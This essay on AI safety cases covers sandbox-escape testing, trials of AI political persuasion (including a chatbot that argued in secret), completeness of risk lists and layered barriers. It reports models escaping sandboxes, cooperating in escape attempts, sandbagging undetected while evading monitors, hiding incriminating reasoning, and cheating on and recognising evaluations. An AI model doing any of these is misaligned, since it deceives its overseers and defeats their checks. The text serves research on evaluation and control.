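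Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to escape from its sandboxes so that engineers can repair the weaknesses the models find. It asks partners to do the same before a test, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Later models can't exploit a repaired flaw, so defenders gain from finding flaws first. But they have to find every flaw that matters, and the model that later runs in the sandbox may be better at finding them than the one that tested it.

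Clean test runs alone can't make up the difference. Suppose a developer plans 30,000 runs and wants the chance of any escape to be below 5%. If the runs are independent, the chance of escape in each must be below about one in 600,000. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, the developer would need about 1.8 million test runs without an escape.

OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, which makes the problem worse. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone some of what the agents did together. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. A test with one agent would have missed what they could do as a group. It could also fail if the model decides that escape is impossible and stops looking, the same kind of judgment that nearly ended Claude's work on AES.

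A developer who cites a sandbox's record of no escapes should state which models tried to get out, how many worked together, how long they tried, and whether anyone has changed the software since.

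## Trials of AI persuasion and the claim that mass persuasion is too hard

Political scientists have measured how well campaigns change large numbers of minds, and their results are the best reason to think that mass persuasion might be too hard for an AI.

### Weak campaigns and sceptical voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone, on the doorstep or through advertising. The best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. The usual explanation for weak campaigns, that the two sides cancel each other out, can't account for this, because an opponent doesn't know which voters are in the control group and so can't aim its reply only at the others.

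Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have already heard everything they care to remember, and that most of them use the party label to decide how to vote. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. They also persuaded people many months before a general election, but the effect wore off before the vote.

In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a page about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, because people have mental mechanisms for judging what to believe and whom to trust. His examples of failure range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's announcement of a talk he gave.

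All of this evidence is about human persuaders. None of them could hold a separate, well-informed conversation with millions of people at once.

### What one conversation with a chatbot does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest trials. In three experiments, UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In total, 19 models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations on 707 issues. One of the most persuasive, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, left people 11.8 points closer to its side on this scale than a control group, which doesn't mean that 11.8% of people changed sides. Just reading a 200-word message written by an AI moved people six or seven points.

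Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and telling it to rely on facts and evidence increased the effect by 27%. Size mattered less, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Personalisation, which many people had feared most, added only 0.43 points to the baseline of 8.5 reported by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product than a cause, since a model told to make things up was no more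 persuasive.

An earlier, much smaller trial had seemed to show that personalisation was powerful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it, though the true figure could plausibly be from 26% to 161%. Without the information, GPT-4 was not measurably more persuasive than a person.

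Salvi and colleagues originally reported that personalised GPT-4 was also more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4. In September 2026, *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). Personalisation may still help, but its effect can't be separated from GPT-4's general ability to argue using this trial.

### Against professional persuaders

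Newer models beat professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised more money than canvassers did for a charity that the canvassers' firm had raised money for.

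Speed explains much of the models' advantage over human debaters. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

These results are hard to reconcile with Mercier's argument. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. However, people answering a paid survey have little at stake and little reason to check what they hear. They may be more careful with a claim that could cost them money.

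### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the effect disappears within months. The trials used different scales, so the table compares only the share of the initial effect that remained.

| Trial | Subject | Time until the follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
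| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK political issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these trials, the effect of a single conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after several months, and the effect of a conversation with a human persuader became too small to detect. The remaining AI effect is small, but it suggests that people were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

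### A chatbot that argued in secret

All these participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

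The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

The covert version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site because so few people were seeing the arguments, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. This limited exposure explains only part of the result. Among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion.

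Users also rated the covert version as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A company might get a larger effect by arguing more forcefully or training its model to persuade, but it would also be easier to catch.

### Finding the people who are open to change

The paid trials tested whether a model can change a given person's mind. On average it can, by a modest amount, if the person agrees to talk. Someone who wants to win a vote has an easier task, because they only need to find the few people who are open to changing their minds.

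Some of these people were among the voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiments, although the average effect was zero. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind nine of the experiments, ran trials early in the campaign to learn which voters responded, then focused on those voters. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. The method failed in other elections, and only an organisation with a lot of money and expertise could use it.

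Targeting persuadable voters relaxes the original problem, because the campaign no longer has to move the typical voter, who is as hard to move as before. None of the AI trials tested whether a model could find persuadable people. The small benefit of personalisation doesn't answer that question either, because personalisation changes the argument rather than who hears it.

A campaign can also win by getting people who already agree to act, without changing anyone's opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The conversations increased signing mostly among people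 who were already sympathetic, but changed attitudes mostly among those who weren't.

The model versions that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures. An evaluator who measured only changes of opinion could therefore conclude that a model was harmless even though it was good at mobilising supporters. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and nobody knows whether the result extends to more demanding actions.

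### Reaching many people cheaply

Mass persuasion requires getting people's attention as well as changing their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of both. In their survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. To see how many people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, they advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages.

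Across three ways of recruiting people, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per extra vote, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison favors chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot would be as persuasive in a real campaign as in the survey, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect. The median expert they consulted expected a video to keep 14%, which would lower its cost to about $7 per vote.

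The researchers also calculated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Reaching people therefore limited the effect more than persuading them did. But a company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to reach people, so the covert experiment is a more relevant test of what it could do.

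### A small effect and a close vote

Even an effect of 1 percentage point could decide a close vote. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and the "yes" side is about to lose by 30,000 votes. Four million voters use the same chatbot, and half of them intend to vote "no". The chatbot's owner secretly makes it argue for "yes". The numbers in this example are invented, except for the effect size, which comes from the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

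$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 20{,}000 \text{ people switch sides}$$

Each switch takes a vote from "no" and gives one to "yes", so the gap closes by 40,000 and "yes" wins by 10,000.

The sum probably overstates the danger. One reason is that the true effect on this question could be zero, since the 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

Attention would also be scarcer outside the experiment. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that comes up naturally in talk about work and money. They cite Anthropic figures that only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, when midterm elections were approaching.

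Basic income was not a prominent issue during the experiment, whereas voters in a referendum would hear competing messages from both campaigns, the press and their friends. Warnings may also weaken the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning shown before the conversation offered some protection.

Finally, the effect would fade over time. If the chatbot talked to voters many months before the vote and only 14% of the effect remained, 2,800 people would switch, and "yes" would still lose by more than 24,000 votes.

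These corrections make the outcome much less likely but not impossible, because even a tiny effect could decide a close enough election. There is fairly good evidence that AI persuasion has little effect on average, but saying that it cannot change the result of an election is a much stronger claim. Ordinary advertising could also tip a close enough vote, so a developer would have to say how much extra risk its system adds.

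### No theorem about voters

No hardness theorem applies to persuasion, and voters, like sandboxes, have no security level. The claim that mass persuasion is too hard therefore rests entirely on what happened when particular persuaders tried particular methods on particular people.

Such a summary can go out of date quickly. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that chatbots and campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive. Ten months later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. There may be firm limits on how far anyone can change people's minds, as some theories of communication predict, but nobody has measured them. The limit on attention has better evidence, although it could loosen as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives.

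Evidence about mass persuasion is also of little use for judging a system that needs to persuade only one person. The AI agent on the company's network could learn what is in the encrypted personnel files from a single employee willing to answer its questions. An average effect of zero on how Americans vote is no evidence that every employee would refuse.

### Persuasion in developers' frameworks

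Developers disagree about whether persuasion should be one of the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated its o1 model "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on people's judgments of how persuasive the model's messages were, which are a poor guide to whether the messages change minds.

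In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

OpenAI's change moved the safety argument away from the claim that the model is unable to persuade people. Usage rules and investigations can reduce harm from a persuasive model, but they aren't evidence that the model is unpersuasive. They also do little to stop a developer that wants to use its own chatbot to influence people. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders audit chatbots by regularly sending them the same questions, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the answers.

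When evaluators do test persuasion, the proxy task can be very different from the harm. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, stood in for a voter, and nearly all the models tested changed its opinion more than half the time. That may be useful for comparing models, but o4-mini has no party loyalty or friends who disagree, and it can't leave the conversation. Testing on people would fix part of this. To support a claim about mass persuasion, the developer would also need to measure how often its users encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, which it is better placed than anyone else to do.

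## How published safety cases deal with routes nobody listed

Before developers test a system for persuasion, hacking or any other danger, they have to decide which routes to harm to test. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at AISI, show how a developer could set out and defend that decision, using an inability argument about cyberattacks as their example.

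### The cyber template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues start with a broad claim and split it into narrower ones until evaluators can test them. At each split, they add a completeness claim, a side-claim that the parts cover everything that matters.

The first split divides the overall risk into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The developer has to argue that no major area is missing and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together.

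The second split divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques people already understand, and novel ones. This list is complete because any attack that isn't conventional is novel. But evaluators can't test a system on attacks nobody has thought of. The developer instead provides evidence that it would notice a novel attack after release, revise the safety case, and take the system offline quickly if necessary. This evidence doesn't show that the system is unable to carry out such an attack, so this branch of the safety case is no longer an inability argument.

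For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The risk is unacceptable if the system makes this person as effective as someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference depends on AI systems and people finding the same attacks easy.

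The proxy tasks in the example are capture-the-flag exercises, one set for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Evaluators set the thresholds by measuring how well people at each skill level do on the same exercises. They then choose the evaluation settings, such as letting the system work alone, letting a person guide it, or comparing people who have the system with people who don't.

Finally, the results must fall below the thresholds, and the developer must argue that the results don't understate what the system can do. Goemans and colleagues consider that they could if the evaluators didn't try hard enough or if the system underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

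| Step | Completeness claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| From all risks to cyberattacks | No major area of risk is missing | Outside reviewers and standard hazard analyses |
| From cyberattacks to conventional and novel ones | Every attack is one or the other | True by definition |
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The chosen risk models cover the attacks that matter | Expert risk modelling and outside checks |
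| From risk models to proxy tasks | Only the choice of tasks and the thresholds need checking | None; an assumption |
| From proxy tasks to evaluation settings | The settings cover the ways people would use the system | Expert opinion |
| From settings to results | Only weak effort or sandbagging could make a score too low | None; an assumption |

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, saying that some of the claims could be false and that uncertainty about completeness is "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". They also note that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer can't list them. In December 2026, for example, British and American officials knew of a new attack on cryptography that they wouldn't describe. AISI calls the template a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also cover the developer's safety culture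 and staff training, among other things. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch of an inability argument would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

### Ten tested routes and one untested

The claims in the template are either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities to them. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

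Suppose a safety case lists ten routes to harm. For each one, the tests justify 99% confidence that the system can't use it, and the ten judgments are independent. The probability that all ten are correct is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the system can use some route missing from the list. If this is independent of the rest, the probability that the system has no usable route falls to

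$$0.904 \times 0.90 \approx 0.814$$

Better tests can raise only the first factor:

| Confidence for each listed route | All ten listed routes closed | No usable route at all |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 81.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Even perfect tests leave the overall figure at 90%. A developer who reported only the middle column would overstate the system's safety in every row.

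Real tests are rarely independent, because the same evaluators often run them all the same way. If one mistake in their method would spoil all ten results, the listed routes might contribute only 1% of doubt instead of nearly 10%. Almost all the remaining doubt would then come from the unlisted route.

The difficulty is that no test of a listed route tells anyone whether the chance of an unlisted one is 10%, 1% or 50%.

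### Why failing a test sets no upper limit

The 99% in this example may also be too generous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on what a system can do but not an upper one. A system that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with another prompt, more training or better tools, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method.

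One cited example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one category. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model different tools and a different way of working. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Taking 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a factor of 20.

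How much an unlisted route matters depends on who might cause the harm. For human misuse, evaluators only need to find more of what a system could do than attackers will. They may have an advantage, such as permission to train the model further, but they lose it if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it). A system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

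Failed tests can't prove that a system is unable to do a task, but they can be strong evidence of it, although Barnett and Thiergart conclude otherwise. A system that fails even much easier versions of a task, the margin that Clymer and colleagues look for, probably can't do the full task by similar means. Knowing how a system works can also sometimes establish an upper limit on its abilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the trivial example that GPT-2, an early language model, can't process audio, which follows from its design and training data. But nobody understands current models well enough to derive a similar limit for hacking or persuasion.

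### Objections from safety engineering

Three researchers at the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases share the name of an engineering practice but use too little of its method. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and testing is only one part of the safety argument. AI developers tend to write their argument after the model is finished, and it often relies on nobody having found a problem. The researchers warn that this could produce "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has already decided to do.

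They also criticise the template's branch on novel attacks, because it offers evidence for the claim without an argument connecting the two. The objection is fair, because a plan to monitor for novel attacks doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the plan could fail if harm occurs faster than the developer can respond, or because the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They leave the solutions to whoever writes the full safety case.

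The York researchers want developers to identify hazards from the beginning, keep a log of them, and make a named person responsible for accepting any remaining risk. The first choice in safety engineering is to eliminate a hazard, which works even against routes nobody has listed. If the company in the earlier example takes its personnel archive off the network and deletes every other copy on it, the agent can't reach the files on that network by any route. General-purpose models offer fewer such opportunities. The researchers accept, for example, that developers can't entirely remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from the enormous amount of text used in training.

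Engineering methods also have limits here. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. Keeping a hazard log would probably make the list of routes longer and more useful, but it wouldn't show that the list was complete, because a log contains only the hazards somebody thought of.

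### A prediction from early 2025

In early 2025, AI companies still relied mainly on their models' inability to do dangerous things. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan, then at METR, expected developers to start arguing that a model couldn't do harm while people were watching it closely, but said they were "not at all" ready to make that case.

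For biological weapons, the prediction came true within months. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, according to the model's *System card* (2025), which describes its abilities and risks. The company released the model with extra safeguards.

For hacking, OpenAI's argument lasted about a year. According to one review of GPT-5.4, the company's safeguards for high cyber capability began with GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February 2026. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed in September that the model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

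Inability arguments survive for other dangers, as the two companies' system cards from September 2026 show.

| Danger | Developer's finding | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic assumes that Claude Mythos 5.1 can give it | Safeguards |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can't, with some uncertainty | Inability, plus safeguards |
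| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can't | Inability |
| Attacks on well-protected computer systems | OpenAI judges that Astra can carry them out | Safeguards and monitoring |
| Advanced biological design | Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds | Inability |

Some of these judgments are close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its judgment about new weapons on the model's weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June and called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.528 on one test of biological design, where the threshold is 0.600, and 0.42 on another test, where the threshold is 0.75. Experts helped choose these thresholds,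 but OpenAI describes them as preliminary and expects to change them.

Anthropic also tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate people. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test no longer seemed to distinguish between strong models.

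Shlegeris was therefore right about known weapons and roughly right about hacking, but too early about the rest. Where inability arguments failed, it was because the models became good enough at dangerous tasks the developers had already listed, not because of an unlisted route. The prediction is evidence that inability arguments go out of date, but it provides little evidence about whether the lists were complete.

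The tests went out of date too. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag exercises, the type of proxy task Goemans and colleagues used, because its models had mastered them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a security-testing company that already considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" in late 2025. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated.

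OpenAI also describes a test in which Astra found a route the test's designers hadn't intended. The task was to turn a particular known software flaw into a working attack. Astra failed, then recalled a different flaw and succeeded with that one.

### Wider margins and better searches

Developers can allow for weak tests by setting their thresholds well below the level they consider dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart recommend this, as do Goemans and colleagues. Cipher designers also leave a safety margin, which is why HAWK-512 was still impractical to break after Anthropic's attack. But even a wide margin may be too small for a jump from 5% to 100%. A margin also covers only the ability that the test measures, so a wide margin in hacking doesn't protect against persuasion.

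Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, so the filters also block some harmless requests.

Stronger elicitation makes the tests more reliable. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little improvement. This is a sensible stopping rule, but a lack of progress can be temporary, as when Claude first called progress on AES impossible and then made some. Barnett and Thiergart would also give outside auditors the same access to models that the developer's staff have, including versions without safety training. Both measures help with the listed routes, but they help with unlisted ones only if the evaluators let the system pursue a goal by any route and record the one it takes.

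Red teams can look directly for routes missing from the list. Most tests check whether a system can follow a known route, so a developer should ask at least one team to ignore the list and reward it for finding new routes. The model under test can also suggest routes.

If two teams listed routes separately, the developer could roughly estimate how many both had missed. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first team lists 20 routes and the second lists 15, with 10 routes on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, the total is about 30. The teams listed 25 different routes between them, so about five are missing.

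This estimate would probably be too low, because teams that have read the same research are likely to find the same routes and miss the same others. The more their findings overlap, the fewer remaining routes the calculation gives. Using teams with different backgrounds would make the estimate more reliable. For the company's archive, one team might be cryptographers and the other people who have investigated office fraud.

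### Assumptions with a trigger for withdrawal

A developer who can't show that a list is complete can at least prepare to find out that it isn't. The safety case would state each important assumption, what would show that it was false, and what the developer would then do. For the archive, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Sign that it is false | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The key exists only on one server | A scan finds a copy in a backup | Cut off the agent and encrypt the archive under a new key |
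| The agent can't contact staff | An employee receives a message from it | Suspend the agent |
| The best published attack on AES-128 is far from practical | A new paper brings the estimate below an agreed level | Move the archive off the network |

Such triggers work better if the developer has to act when it can no longer rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. OpenAI did this with Astra. It strengthened its safeguards after preliminary tests, before it had concluded that the model was at the Critical level, and paused internal work that didn't comply with the stronger safeguards.

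The people who decide whether a trigger has been met may lose money if it has. Barnett and Thiergart expect pressure to find quick, incomplete fixes or to dismiss an alarming result on the grounds that the science of testing is immature. Even without such pressure, people may miss a warning or fail to act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside body with the power to suspend a system would be less exposed to the developer's incentives. But no one can withdraw a model once its weights are public, because other people will have copies.

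A trigger also limits harm only after something has gone wrong, so it may be enough for a system that leaks a few records, but not for one that could cause a catastrophe within hours.

### Barriers with unrelated weaknesses

Unlike a test, a barrier can close routes that nobody has thought of. For example, removing an agent's internet connection blocks every attack that needs the internet. Suppose that a barrier in the earlier illustration would stop an unlisted route nine times out of ten. The 10% chance of a usable unlisted route would fall to 1%, and the overall figure would rise from 81% to about 90%, even if the barrier did not block any of the listed routes.

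Adding a second barrier helps much more if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together at least 5% of the time.

Cryptographers apply this principle in hybrid schemes. Two computers agree on one secret using an older method and another using a post-quantum method, then combine both secrets into a single key. An eavesdropper who breaks only one method still can't compute the key. Bernstein recommends such hybrids on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), partly because new schemes can fail through faulty software or new mathematics. A hybrid can protect against both, even if nobody predicted the specific failure.

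CIRG, the panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice results, made several recommendations along these lines:

- Users should choose the highest security level that each application can support.
- They should consider hybrids whose parts rely on different mathematics.
- Engineers should design systems so that they can replace a single scheme quickly.
- NIST and similar bodies should standardise more varied schemes, even if these are less efficient.
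- AI companies should share what they tried to break, what resisted, and how much effort they spent.

The last recommendation would be just as useful for AI safety cases. If developers published their unsuccessful searches for new routes, reviewers could distinguish a list that has survived a serious search from one that somebody wrote quickly.

CIRG also advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because their existing systems need far less quantum computing to break than post-quantum ones. In AI, too, a barrier with a theoretical weakness can still be much better than none while engineers look for a perfect one.

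HAWK's quick withdrawal shows how fast a field can act when it has prepared for failure. But according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to check it before it became public.

### Where cryptography is a poor model

HAWK was easy to withdraw because it was only a candidate for a standard. A popular AI model has paying customers, and other companies may have built products on it. The people who decide whether to withdraw it usually work for the company that sells it.

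It was also clear that HAWK had failed, because its designers had promised a certain security level and other cryptographers could check the mathematics and run Anthropic's program. The claim "This system can't manipulate an election" has no such definition of failure. Publishing a dangerous route so that others can check it might also help someone use it, whereas the HAWK attack endangered no system in use.

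Hybrid encryption still protects data if one of its two parts fails, because an eavesdropper has to break both. Two barriers around an AI provide the same protection only against routes that pass through both. The company could encrypt its archive twice with unrelated ciphers, but an employee could still tell the agent what the files contain, and neither cipher would block that unlisted route.

Barriers with unrelated weaknesses are also harder to find for AI than for encryption. Developers often use one language model to monitor another, and the two may have learned from much of the same data. One clever prompt might defeat both a model's training to refuse harmful requests and a second model that reads its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which weakens every monitor that depends on reading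 it. Limiting network access avoids that weakness, as does requiring a person to approve each request for sensitive data, although that person may still be open to persuasion.
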